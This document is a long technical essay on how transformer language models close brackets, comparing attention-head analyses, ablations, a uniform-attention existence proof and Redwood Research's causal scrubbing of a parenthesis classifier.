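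$$\hat{M}_{tt} = \frac{u_t^\top W_{OV}\, e_t}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

Dividing each raw entry by the lengths of its two vectors can change the ranking. Suppose the comma has a raw entry of 3.0 and vectors of lengths 2 and 3, while the quotation mark has a raw entry of 0.6 and two vectors of length 1. The comma's raw entry is five times as large, but its corrected value is 0.5, below the quotation mark's 0.6. In B5H0, the quotation mark ranked first with or without the correction, so long vectors don't explain its position.

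Panchal slightly overstated the case in calling the eigenvectors a dead end. Dividing every row and column of the table by the appropriate length produces a corrected table with its own eigenvectors. These would still be blends of many characters, though, and the diagonal shows more directly which characters the head copies. The corrected values are good for comparing characters, but they don't measure how far a logit moves, because the model computes its logits with the full-length vectors.

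### Quotation pairing gives way to induction

The quotation mark's self-copy value was 0.594, the highest of any character. When B5H0 attends to a quotation mark, it makes another one more likely. Quotation marks come in pairs, so Panchal wondered whether the head had learned to pair them.

Some character has to come first in any such list, so a quotation mark in first place doesn't by itself show that the head follows a rule of grammar. The value was still a reason to examine the head's attention, because if B5H0 pairs quotation marks, it should attend from inside a quotation to the unpaired mark more than to other characters.

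Panchal wrote a handful of prompts and recorded which character received the most attention. The head attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as an induction head does. This usually wasn't a matching quotation mark.

The clearest evidence came from two prompts that differed in one word. When the word was "cat", the head attended to the "a", the character after the earlier "c". When it was "dog", the head attended to the "o", the character after the earlier "d". If the head matched opening and closing marks, its attention would not have shifted, because changing the animal doesn't open or close a quotation.

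"Cat" and "dog" are the same length, however, so "a" and "o" are in the same place. A head that always looked a fixed number of characters back would also have shifted from "a" to "o", so the swap alone can't rule this out. Two other prompts make it unlikely. One contained no repetition, and the other contained a quotation that had already closed. Neither called for induction, and in both the head attended to the first position, a default target that researchers call an attention sink. A fixed-distance head would still have looked the same number of characters back.

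The induction explanation also failed on one prompt that did contain a repetition, where the head's attention peaked on an "r" instead of the character induction predicts. Panchal kept this result in the table of verdicts but did not explain it. The head may match more than the current character. In a character-level model, a letter such as "e" may have occurred dozens of times, so matching a single letter does little to help predict the next one, and it would make sense for the head to look for places where the last several characters agree. Repeated random sequences, the usual test for induction heads, would show how long a match B5H0 needs.

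The prompts count against quotation pairing as the head's main job, but B5H0 could still help the model to close quotations. Printed dialogue often has a quotation mark straight after a full stop. An induction head that reaches a new full stop can attend to the mark that followed the last one, and copying then raises the logit of another mark. Consider two strings of equal length:

`Oh, "No." He ran.`

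`Oh, "No." "I ran.`

Only in the second string should a quotation mark follow the final full stop. An induction head that matches on the full stop alone would attend to the quotation mark after `No.` in both strings, and would make a quotation mark a more likely prediction in both. A head that pairs quotation marks would attend to the mark before `I` in the second string and to the sink in the first. Someone who looked only at the prediction for the second string would conclude that the induction head closes quotations.

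Both strings start with `Oh` so that the first quotation mark isn't also the attention sink.

### Why copying looks like pairing

A head that pairs straight quotation marks must attend to `"` and raise the logit of `"`, as does a copying head that attends to `"`. Both functions would produce a positive number in the same diagonal cell of the OV circuit, so the value in that cell cannot distinguish them.

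The size of the entry doesn't help much either. A head that copies might well copy quotation marks more strongly than letters, because a quotation mark in a passage is a good sign that another will follow. Training could strengthen the entry for that reason, even if the head doesn't identify which mark is still open.

Curly quotation marks would remove part of the ambiguity because the opening and closing marks are different characters. Pairing would require the opening mark to raise the closing mark's score, which pure copying would not do. Brackets already differ in this way, so the entry from "(" to ")" is off the diagonal. Copying alone would not be expected to produce a large value there, so a positive value is better evidence of pairing than the diagonal value of 0.594 was.

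This is still evidence about only one of the two things a head must do to match brackets. The head must also pick out the "(" that is still open, which depends on the brackets that came after it. The QK circuit has to make this choice using information from earlier layers. In principle, two layers are enough. The first can count how many brackets are open at each position, and the second can use the count to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

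### The bracket entries

Panchal found a striking pattern in B5H0's bracket entries. Attending to "(" raised ")" by 0.556. The other three entries had these signs:

| B5H0 attends to | Effect on `(` | Effect on `)` |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | raises it | raises it (0.556) |
| `)` | lowers it | lowers it |

Panchal noted that this could be learned bracket grammar. An open bracket makes a closing one likely, and a bracket that has just closed makes another closing one unlikely. The positive effect of "(" on itself would allow for nested brackets.

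A simpler description of the same four signs is that B5H0 makes both kinds of bracket more likely after "(" and less likely after ")". A dedicated closing mechanism should affect the two outputs differently, since the next bracket after "(" is usually ")" and not another "(". The signs alone can't settle this, but the closing interpretation would be more plausible if the effect sizes showed that "(" raises ")" much more than it raises "(".

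The figure of 0.556 also needs a baseline, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If attending to "(" raised every character's logit by 0.556, the probabilities would not change. The effect depends on how much ")" rises compared with competing characters, such as letters and spaces. If 0.556 is an ordinary logit and a competing character's logit doesn't change, full attention to "(" multiplies the odds of ")" against that character by about 1.7, and half attention multiplies them by about 1.3. These would be modest but possibly useful increases.

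### Where the head looks

Panchal then tested the head's attention, again with a few handwritten sentences. B5H0 tended to attend to brackets, but it didn't distinguish a bracket that still needed closing from one that had already been closed. Panchal concluded that it simply followed the latest bracket. For example, it did so in two prompts that both had "(" at position 3, one of which also had ")" at position 11.

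The nested case was this string:

`A (B (C) D`

Counting from zero, the brackets are at positions 2, 5 and 7. The ")" at position 7 closes the "(" at position 5, so when the model reaches `D`, only the "(" at position 2 is still open. A bracket-matching head should attend to that open bracket. B5H0 gave more attention to the closed inner bracket at position 5, although Panchal describes the result as a near-tie.

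This is reasonable evidence against depth tracking but weaker evidence for the latest-bracket rule, because the latest bracket in the string is the ")" at position 7, which was not one of the two brackets Panchal compared. A head that followed the latest bracket of any kind would attend to position 7, and a head that followed the latest *opening* bracket would attend to position 5. The two rules have opposite effects on the prediction, since B5H0 lowers ")" when it attends to ")" and raises it when it attends to "(".

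Induction could also produce this result. There are spaces at positions 1, 4 and 8, and an opening bracket follows each of the first two. An induction head at the third space would attend about equally to the brackets at positions 2 and 5, because they followed earlier spaces. If the attention came from that space, induction predicts a near-tie between the two characters whether or not they are brackets. From `D`, which hasn't occurred before, induction predicts attention to the sink. Opening brackets nearly always follow a space in English, so any bracket prompt with ordinary spacing has this problem unless the experimenter chooses the query character carefully.

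### Is the bracket mechanism inert?

Panchal concluded that B5H0 is a copying head whose OV circuit contains half of a bracket-completion mechanism. In Panchal's view, the QK circuit never learned to direct attention to the correct bracket, so the mechanism is "half-built" and has no function.

The reported attention patterns suggest that B5H0 could be a working bracket closer rather than inert. If it follows the latest bracket, its OV entries would correctly raise ")" in `A (B`, where the latest bracket is "(", and lower it in `A (B) C`, where the latest bracket is ")". This rule works whenever brackets aren't nested. It can fail when they are, but nested brackets are rare in most prose.

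Even the nested example isn't clearly a failure. If the head attends to the "(" at position 5, which is already closed, it still makes ")" more likely, and ")" is the correct bracket. Its output is much the same as if it had attended to the right "(". To show an error in a head that attends to the latest opening bracket, the prompt must contain a "(" but have no bracket still open.

The model may also have had little reason to learn exact matching. If a text has only round brackets, the model just needs to know whether any bracket is open, because the same character closes all of them. With several types of bracket, it has to find the matching opening bracket to predict which character closes it.

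Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied models in that position. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on artificial sequences containing 20 to 40 types of bracket. In their main models, the second-layer head put about 98% or more of its attention on the bracket that was still open, compared with around 1.3% if it had attended equally to every position. When they blocked the head from attending to that position on the harder versions of the task, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 from above 0.99, to roughly the level of guessing among the bracket types. Blocking a randomly chosen position instead lowered accuracy by 0.014.

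B5H0 has had no comparable test. Panchal reported no ablation, and without one, the attention patterns can't establish whether the model uses the bracket entries. In a later comment, Panchal called the checks "still observational" and accepted that stronger tests might overturn the conclusions, a caveat that applies to both halves of the claim. The post also doesn't report how well the model closes brackets, so the whole model may do this badly, or it may do it well using another head.

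It is also uncertain whether the OV half is already in place. The 0.556 comes from the plain embedding of "(", but B5H0 is in the last block, so its input is a vector that five earlier blocks have changed. The output side is less of a concern because only the MLP in the same block comes between the head and the final logits.

"Half-built" also implies something about how the mechanism developed. The model might have begun to develop a bracket mechanism and stopped, or it might have had one earlier in training and replaced it. The entries could also be a side effect of whatever else the head does. Researchers can't tell an unfinished mechanism from a leftover one using the final weights alone, but they could by comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

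### The pairs and interventions that would test it

The bracket question needs prompts on which the proposed rules disagree. These three strings have the same length and end with the same character:

| What B5H0 does | `A (B, (C) D` | `A (B) (C) D` | `A (B), (C D` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches brackets | first `(`; raises `)` | sink; writes little | second `(`; raises `)` |
| Follows the latest bracket | `)` after `C`; lowers `)` | `)` after `C`; lowers `)` | second `(`; raises `)` |
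| Follows the latest opening bracket | second `(`; raises `)` | second `(`; raises `)` | second `(`; raises `)` |
| Induction only | sink; writes little | sink; writes little | sink; writes little |

Each cell gives the position that receives the most attention from `D` and the resulting effect on the next character. The first two strings are the minimal pair, differing only in whether a comma or a closing bracket follows `B`, which decides whether the outer bracket is still open. A bracket-matching head has to respond to this difference, while both latest-bracket rules predict no change because everything from the second "(" onwards is identical. The third string is a check that the head attends to an open bracket when the task is easy. `D` occurs nowhere else, so induction can't be mistaken for any of the other rules.

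Three strings aren't enough for a result. A proper test would need several hundred sentences in the style of the training text, with varied wording and distances between brackets, and with a final character that hasn't appeared earlier. It should report the average attention on each bracket as well as the top position. The top positions alone wouldn't show near-ties, or cases in which the top bracket received only a small share because most of the attention was on the sink.

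Before intervening, the experimenter should check that the model gives ")" a higher probability in the first string than in the second. If it doesn't, no part of the model is tracking nested brackets, and the remaining question is whether B5H0 helps with simple ones.

Removing the whole head would be a poor way to answer that, because B5H0 appears to do induction and the model would probably get worse wherever text repeats, including at brackets in repeated phrases. Blocking attention to particular positions, as Sharma and colleagues did, is more selective. On held-out text, the experimenter would take the position just before each real closing bracket, stop B5H0 from attending to any earlier bracket, let the softmax redistribute the attention, and record the change in the log-probability of ")". The matched control would block a non-bracket character that had received about the same amount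 of attention. If the mechanism is inert, the two changes should be about equal. A clearly larger drop from blocking the brackets would show that the model uses them.

It would help to record the change in the logit of ")" as well as whether ")" remains the top prediction. If another head also promotes ")", it may remain the top prediction even without B5H0's contribution. The other heads in the last block run at the same time as B5H0, so removing B5H0 doesn't change their outputs. This makes the change in the logit easier to interpret than it would be for an earlier head.

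A second intervention would test the OV circuit by forcing B5H0 to put all its attention on the open bracket and measuring which logits rise. The control would force its attention onto a comma or a letter at a similar distance. If the logit for ")" rises well above those for other characters only when the head attends to "(", the OV circuit can raise ")" from the vectors it receives in practice. If forced attention does not raise ")", the 0.556 was an artefact of reading the table from plain embeddings.

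Panchal's conclusion would be right if blocking attention to the brackets made no difference and forcing attention to them made ")" more likely. Other results would require a different description of the head. For example, if both interventions had an effect, B5H0 would help close brackets some of the time, and the minimal pair would show whether it tracked the most recent bracket or the one still open.

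The result of an intervention can depend on where in the model it is made. Sharma and colleagues could partly decode nesting depth (the number of brackets open at a given point) from the residual stream of their models. Removing the directions that encoded it hardly affected accuracy, but removing related directions from the head's queries and keys reduced attention to the open bracket by between 0.78 and 0.89. The first intervention alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use this information, and would have missed the directions' effect on where the head attends. In one of their training runs, the bracket-matching attention appeared in the first layer instead of the second, so someone who retrained the Nietzsche model from Panchal's published code might find the same behaviour in a different head, or not find it at all.

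The choice of text matters for a similar reason. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models often rely temporarily on a simple heuristic early in training, and remnants of the circuits behind it may still affect judgements on inputs unlike the training data. A null result on ordinary Nietzsche would therefore show only that the bracket entries do nothing on that text. To test whether they do nothing in general, researchers would need to repeat the blocking experiment on text the model has rarely seen, such as long runs of brackets or computer code.

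## Closing brackets in GPT-2 and other language models

To close a bracket correctly, a language model has to get information from the opening bracket to the position where the closing one belongs. The obvious way is for a head at the later position to attend to the opening bracket, as in the models that Sharma and colleagues trained. Those models had only two layers with one head in each, so there were few other routes. A larger model has many, and both experimental and mathematical evidence suggests that a model can close brackets without any head that matches opening brackets to closing ones.

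### Two candidates in GPT-2 small

In *Who cares about brackets?*, Clark, Roman and Thurnherr (2023) searched GPT-2 small for the part that tracks whether a position is inside round brackets. They did this exploratory work at a hackathon, and it has not been peer reviewed. It is useful mostly because they reported each failed attempt.

Researchers first examined attention patterns. If a head tracks open brackets, tokens inside a pair of brackets should attend to the "(" much more than tokens after the ")" do. On random sequences, head 3 in layer 10 (L10H3) and head 5 in layer 2 (L2H5) fit this pattern best. The same two heads stood out on 27 sentences written by GPT-4, though L10H3 less clearly.

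Tokens inside the brackets are always closer to the "(" than tokens after the closing bracket, so a head that favours recent tokens would also pass this test. A head that attends to the latest bracket of any kind would pass too. Clark and colleagues noted that a head might also attend to "(" to measure the phrase's length. They found no further evidence that either head helped to close brackets.

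### Blocking the route to the bracket

Next, they took a prompt on which the model predicted ")" and stopped the final position from attending to "(" by setting that attention score to minus infinity. Doing this in any single head made no difference, and doing it in every head at once made little. The model stopped predicting ")" only when they prevented every later position from attending to "(". When they blocked more layers and positions step by step, the probability of ")" never changed suddenly.

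The information must therefore be able to reach the final position through the words in between. In one of their later prompts, "The main house (once grand and very elegant", the word "once" could attend to the "(" in an early layer and add information about it to its own residual stream. In a later layer, "elegant" could attend to "once" and copy that information. The head responsible for this second step would attend to an ordinary word, so its attention pattern would not suggest any connection to brackets.

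This shows that the model doesn't need direct attention from the final position to the "(", at least on that prompt. A head could still attend there as a second route. The converse test would block only the words in between and leave the final position free to attend to the "(", to see whether the direct route is sufficient.

### A two-head candidate and five hypotheses

Clark and colleagues then tried a simpler case, where the closing bracket comes almost immediately after the opening one. They ran the model on a string containing "(" and patched in activations from a run on the same string with ")" in place of "(". Patching the attention output of the first three layers reduced the probability of ")" to almost zero. When they patched pairs of heads, L1H5 and L2H1 had a particularly strong effect.

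They wrote down five hypotheses about what this pair might be doing and changed the prompts to test them. They didn't assign each result to a hypothesis, but the matches are fairly clear:

| Hypothesis about the two heads | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| The effect is an accident of this example | Changing earlier text or the final token made no noticeable difference; patching "(" over ")" reversed the effect |
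| They predict ")" straight after "(" and do nothing more general | Patching in a random word instead of ")" did not reproduce the drop, and sometimes made ")" more likely |
| They signal that ")" should not follow ")" | Starting from ")" and patching in a random word had no effect linked to these heads |
| They track whether a position is inside round brackets | The random word should have removed the evidence of an open bracket, but the drop did not appear |
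| They track being inside brackets of any type | The pattern broke down with square brackets |

Clark and colleagues thought the heads had more to do with detecting a closing bracket than an opening one, but they weren't confident even of that. The results are hard to reconcile with any simple account. If the two heads added a fixed amount to the logit of ")" for each token they read, a random word would need to have roughly the same effect as "(" in one test and as ")" in another, yet swapping the two brackets had a large effect. Perhaps later layers alter the heads' effect depending on the rest of the string, or the effect varied with the choice of random word.

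L1H5 also attends between words of the same category, so a description that covered only brackets was likely to be incomplete.

Stopping after the first replacement would have been a mistake, because replacing "(" with ")" changes both the token and whether a bracket is open.

### Is the probability of ")" a good measure?

In their last tests, Clark and colleagues returned to longer sentences and averaged the activations over several of them, once with the opening bracket and once without. The two averages differed most at the "(" itself, but also at later words, as one would expect if those words relay the information. When the researchers patched the averages into individual layers or blocks of layers, they found no part that was clearly responsible. A search that added layers one at a time suggested that the later layers were responsible, but blocking the last few lowered the probability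 of ")" only gradually.

All of these tests used the probability of ")" to measure whether the model detects an open bracket. Clark and colleagues doubted this measure because the probability also depends on whether the model treats the phrase as complete. A low probability could mean that no bracket is open, or that it's too early to close one. In an example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a small language model's predictions varied widely even though the bracket was open throughout. The model gave `>` a probability of 0.119 after `< u`, didn't predict a closing bracket after `< u ,`, and gave `>` a probability of 0.547 after `< u , v`.

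Clark and colleagues argued that this is only partly a problem. GPT-2 small places closing brackets accurately, so it must use some information about earlier brackets, even if only whether the latest one was "(" or ")". Researchers can then look for whatever information lets the model predict ")". This is a fair reply to the worry that the model lacks the concept altogether, but the probability of ")" is still hard to interpret, because a patch that lowers it may have affected how the model processes the phrase rather than its information about brackets. Comparing pairs of sentences that end in the same words, where only one has an open bracket, would help separate these effects.

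### Reliable and unreliable heads

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a related task in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked why models get the number of closing brackets wrong in simple code. A typical prompt ends with `print(str(691`, which needs `))`. In all seven models, one, two, three and four closing brackets are each a single token, so the model has to choose among four tokens. All of the models were at least 99% accurate when the answer was one or two brackets, but many failed with three or four:

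| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets | Heads in total | Heads reliable for one number | Heads reliable for two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
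| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

To classify a head, Rai and colleagues multiplied its output at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on the logits. They counted a head as correct on a prompt if it raised the correct token's logit at least as much as that of any of the other three tokens. A head was reliable for a given number of brackets if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts for that number. If a head was reliable for more than one number, they took it to be the final step of a "sound mechanism". They regarded the rest as "faulty mechanisms", which help on some prompts and add noise on others.

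Heads need to be tested on more than one number of brackets, because a head that always favours `))`, whatever the input, is right on every prompt that needs two brackets and wrong on all the others. Many of the heads that were reliable for only one number could be of this kind. L10H3, one of the two heads that Clark and colleagues first noticed, passed only for two brackets, so this result gives little reason to return to the idea that it tracks brackets.

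The most impressive head was L30H0 in CodeLlama, which was right almost 100% of the time for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%. Rai and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open. But their prompts contained no closed brackets, so this was always the first function in the line. The number of brackets needed also increased with the length of the line. L30H0 might therefore track open brackets, or it might respond to how far back `print` is. A prompt such as `print(str(691), str(454` would help to separate these possibilities, because it has three opening brackets but needs only two closing ones. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) provide some evidence that CodeLlama has the information needed to track open brackets. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, they found heads that precisely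 track how many brackets have already closed, though these heads don't always promote the right number of missing ones.

Rai and colleagues also found that hardly any components promoted the correct token selectively. Most of those that promoted it also promoted wrong ones, and the model's prediction came from adding up many such contributions. They suspected that the models failed because unreliable components outweighed reliable ones, and tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four numbers of brackets, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets.

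The models remained almost perfect on one and two brackets, so the change didn't just make them favour longer tokens. It also did little harm to other coding. With 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 30.48% to 29.87%. Pythia's rose from 10.36% to 10.97% and Llama 2's from 11.58% to 17.07%.

These results support the view that most of the models already contained what they needed to give the right answer. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the template, because the test prompts differed from the training prompts only in the three-digit number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. Interference also can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each had one head that was reliable for four brackets, and their strengthened heads were about equally selective, but the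 method worked in GPT-2 Medium and not in GPT-2 Small, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### Correct models without bracket-matching attention

The experiments don't show whether a model could close every bracket correctly without a matching head. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that it could for a simplified language of balanced brackets of several types, nested up to a fixed depth. Their main theorem is about transformers with two layers and one head per layer. It assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there, and that the model makes the best possible predictions on sequences of every length.

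The idea behind the proof is that a pair of brackets that has already closed is irrelevant to what comes next, so its two members should cancel out. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's outputs for an opening bracket and its match, and let $q$ be the output for the closing bracket at the current position. Leaving out an overall scale, which layer normalisation removes, the pair contributes

$$e^{\,o^\top W_K^\top W_Q q}\; W_V o \;+\; e^{\,c^\top W_K^\top W_Q q}\; W_V c$$

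The two terms can cancel if $W_V o$ and $W_V c$ point in opposite directions and their lengths make up for the difference in attention. Those lengths are fixed, so the ratio between the two attention weights has to be the same for every closing bracket that might be at the current position. For any two of them, $q$ and $q'$, this gives the balance condition:

$$(o - c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, (q - q') = 0$$

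Wen and colleagues showed that a model needs this condition, apart from some technical exceptions. If each closed pair left a small remainder, enough pairs would swamp the information about which bracket was still open. They also showed that a model can be built around the condition if the MLP after the second attention layer is large enough.

The condition allows a head to attend equally to everything, so the head doesn't have to attend mainly to the open bracket. In the string `[ ( { }`, for example, the vectors for `{` and `}` are exact opposites and cancel under uniform attention, which leaves one vector for a `[` at depth 1 and one for a `(` at depth 2. The current depth is 2, so the MLP picks out the `(` and predicts `)`. The first layer can also use uniform attention to compute the depth, by counting opening brackets minus closing ones. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to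 be uniform and trained the rest of the model, the model reached over 99% accuracy.

Such a model matches brackets in its value vectors and MLP, so the attention pattern doesn't show the matching. When Panchal's head B5H0 attends to "(", it raises the logit of ")", and when it attends to ")", it lowers that logit. This is suggestive because a head that kept a running count would need opposite effects like these. But it would also have to spread its attention over all the brackets, and the two effects would have to be the right size to cancel.

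An existence proof doesn't show what training produces, so Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer models on sequences with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All were at least 97% accurate, but most didn't attend mainly to the open bracket. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of separately trained models was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model encoded position, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to a particular minimal form, so some designs do lead to consistent patterns. The trained models were also much less accurate on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training, so they had not learned the perfect solution in the theorem.

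Sharma and colleagues may have found such sharp bracket matching, in models with the same number of layers and heads as those of Wen and colleagues, because their models had to handle more combinations of bracket type and depth. In their proof, Wen and colleagues give each combination its own direction. Two types and four depths need only 8 directions, which fit easily into their models' vectors of length 50. The models of Sharma and colleagues had at least 20 types and 10 depths, or 200 combinations, in vectors of length 64 or less. Attending to the one relevant bracket may have been easier for these models to learn than cancelling all the others. Neither group tested this explanation.

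Attention patterns can also look meaningful without explaining how a model does its task. Wen and colleagues trained models to copy their input, which the residual stream can do without attention, yet some heads still attended mainly to closing brackets.

### No such head, a distributed function or a failed search

When a search for a bracket-matching head finds none, there may be no such head, bracket matching may be distributed across many parts of the model, or the method may have missed the head. Clark and colleagues considered all three explanations and leaned towards the distributed one, but were reluctant to conclude this definitively.

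To show that no head in a model matches brackets, researchers would need to examine every head's attention from every position, on prompts where matching predicts a different target from recency or induction. In the uniform-attention models, no head can match brackets because each one spreads its attention evenly. Researchers have not run this test on GPT-2 small. Clark and colleagues screened its heads for attention to "(" and found candidates that they couldn't confirm, but this doesn't rule out a bracket-matching head.

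A claim that a function is distributed needs positive evidence. The blocking experiment provides some, because it showed that information about the "(" can reach the final position through other words. Whether heads share the work is a separate question. Several heads might each be able to do the job alone, or each might supply only part of the answer. Pythia-6.9b looks more like the first case. Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and strengthening either set brought the model to about 100% accuracy on four brackets. This shows that either set is enough when amplified, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

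*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a clear example of attention layers sharing work. It traced how a four-layer model with 67 million parameters closes the angle bracket in `< u , v`. One attention layer brings information about the `<` to the final position, where it helps the next layer search for an opening bracket. When the researchers removed the relevant output parts of that second layer, the probability of `>` fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while `)` rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict a closing bracket, but not the right type. A set of 14 parts predicted `>` correctly when the researchers removed everything else, but failed completely when they chose the removals to do as much damage as possible, so the set is a very incomplete account of how the model closes the bracket. This evidence covers only one short expression in one small model.

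A task can also look spread across many heads because researchers have combined results from separate training runs. *SMolLM* (2026) reports on small models that generate molecules as text. In the larger of two models, removing one early head raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In the smaller model, the average increase over three training runs was 10 points, and the head responsible differed between runs. *SMolLM* concludes that the smaller model spreads bracket matching across its heads. That fits one run, in which no head accounted for more than 3 points. But if the 10 points are the average of the largest increase in each run, the other two runs must have averaged about 13.5. Each of those two runs may have had one fairly important head, though not necessarily the same one.

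Even within one model, the number of attention heads needed can depend on the task. Rai and colleagues searched for the smallest set of heads that would preserve at least 90% of a model's performance, while keeping all the MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, one head at one position was enough for prompts needing one or two closing brackets, but the set for three brackets contained 1,264 combinations of head and position.

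The remaining possibility is that the search failed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form about 10,000 pairs but 480 million sets of five, so nobody can try every combination. The method that Rai and colleagues used to classify heads measures only direct effects on the logits at the last position, so it would miss a head that passes bracket information from one word to another.

Researchers can check a method by running it on a model whose mechanism is already known. The blocking test has in effect passed this check, because Sharma and colleagues used the same intervention and accuracy collapsed. When blocking has little effect in GPT-2 small, that is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on direct attention to the "(". No one has checked the searches over pairs of heads and averaged activations in this way. Researchers could try them on a classifier trained only on parentheses, or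 on one of the small models with a reported bracket circuit. If the searches missed a known mechanism there, their failure to find one in GPT-2 small would be very weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

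## A parenthesis classifier tested by causal scrubbing

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied a small transformer trained only to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Its researchers first worked out by hand what each attention head seemed to do. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) then introduced a method for testing such explanations and applied it to this model. The method turns an explanation into a list of changes that should leave the model's performance intact if the explanation is right, makes them all at once and measures how much of the performance remains. It exposed several mistakes in the researchers' explanation, but one of its inventors later wrote that he didn't really know what its scores meant.

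The model has three layers with two heads each and no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. It classifies each string at a start token in position 0, before the first bracket. The researchers tested it on random strings, about 26% of them balanced, and it classified 99.99% correctly. They left out the trickier strings from its training data, which it classified less accurately, so their account covers only how the model classifies random strings.

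### The proposed algorithm

A simple way to check whether a string is balanced is to read it from right to left and track the nesting depth, adding one at each ")" and subtracting one at each "(". The string is balanced if the depth ends at zero (the equal-count test) and never falls below zero (the nesting test). Reading from left to right would also work, but this model produces its output at the left-hand end, which is probably why it learned to go right to left.

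An attention head computes weighted averages, so it is better suited to proportions than to running totals. The researchers therefore proposed that the model uses $p_i$, the share of "(" among the brackets from position $i$ to the end of the string. The depth is zero when this share is one half and negative when it is more. The equal-count test becomes $p_1 = 1/2$, and the nesting test becomes $p_i \le 1/2$ at every position.

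Here are both versions for the balanced string `(())()` and the unbalanced string `())(()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced string | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth, from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of "(" | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unbalanced string | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth, from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
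| Share of "(" | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both strings have three opening and three closing brackets, so both pass the equal-count test. The second fails the nesting test at position 4, where a "(" has no closing bracket left to pair with.

The researchers named each head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, and assigned the steps as follows:

- Head 0.0 attends about equally to its own position and all later ones. It writes in one direction for "(" and in almost exactly the opposite direction for ")", so its output at position $i$ encodes $p_i$.
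- The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn these shares into test results. The result of the equal-count test ends up at position 1, and each position gets its own result for the nesting test.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the equal-count result from position 1 to position 0.
- Head 2.1 attends mostly to positions that failed the nesting test, and writes evidence at position 0 that the string is unbalanced.

None of these heads matches an opening bracket to its partner. The first layer counts brackets by spreading its attention widely, and the MLPs do the remaining computation. This mechanism resembles the uniform-attention models that Wen and colleagues constructed.

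On the unbalanced string above, heads 1.0 and 2.0 should detect no failure, and head 2.1 should push the classifier towards "unbalanced" because of position 4. The researchers checked these roles by estimating how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 each shifted the classifier's output on many random strings. The results were as expected for strings that failed only the equal-count test. But head 2.0 also pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the nesting test, even though it was not supposed to detect nesting failures. Head 2.1 missed some of the strings that failed both tests. The account was therefore wrong or incomplete, but these estimates did not measure how much that mattered.

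### Causal scrubbing on one string

If head 2.0 carries only the result of the equal-count test, its output on any string that passes the test should be interchangeable with its output on any other string that passes. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis permits.

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count result, head 2.1 carries the nesting result, and nothing else that feeds directly into the final classifier matters. With `(())()` as the reference string, one trial could go like this:

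1. Note that the reference string is balanced and passes both tests.
2. Pick a random string that passes the equal-count test, such as `()(())`, run the model on it and keep the output of head 1.0 at the start token.
3. Pick another string that passes the equal-count test, such as `))((`, and keep the output of head 2.0.
4. Pick a string that passes the nesting test, such as `()))`, and keep the output of head 2.1. This string has too many closing brackets, but its depth never falls below zero when read from the right.
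5. For everything else, pick any string at all, such as `)(((`.
6. Add these pieces together, pass the sum to the final classifier and compute the loss against the reference string's label, "balanced".

The model never processes the reference string, but if the hypothesis is right, it should still output "balanced", because each important component carries the same information as it would on that string. The researchers ran 2,000 trials for each hypothesis, drawing from 100,000 strings.

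Redwood Research's team preferred replacing a component's output with its output on another string to setting it to zero or to its average. They explained that they were testing whether the component carries no relevant information, which is different from whether the model would work without it. A zero or an average may also be unlike anything the model normally receives. They gave the example of a model that uses a spare component whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component would activate the spare, so the main one would look useless. Swapping in its output from an unrelated input would give the model wrong information and reveal that the model depends on it.

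The result of all the trials is an average loss, which the researchers converted to a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

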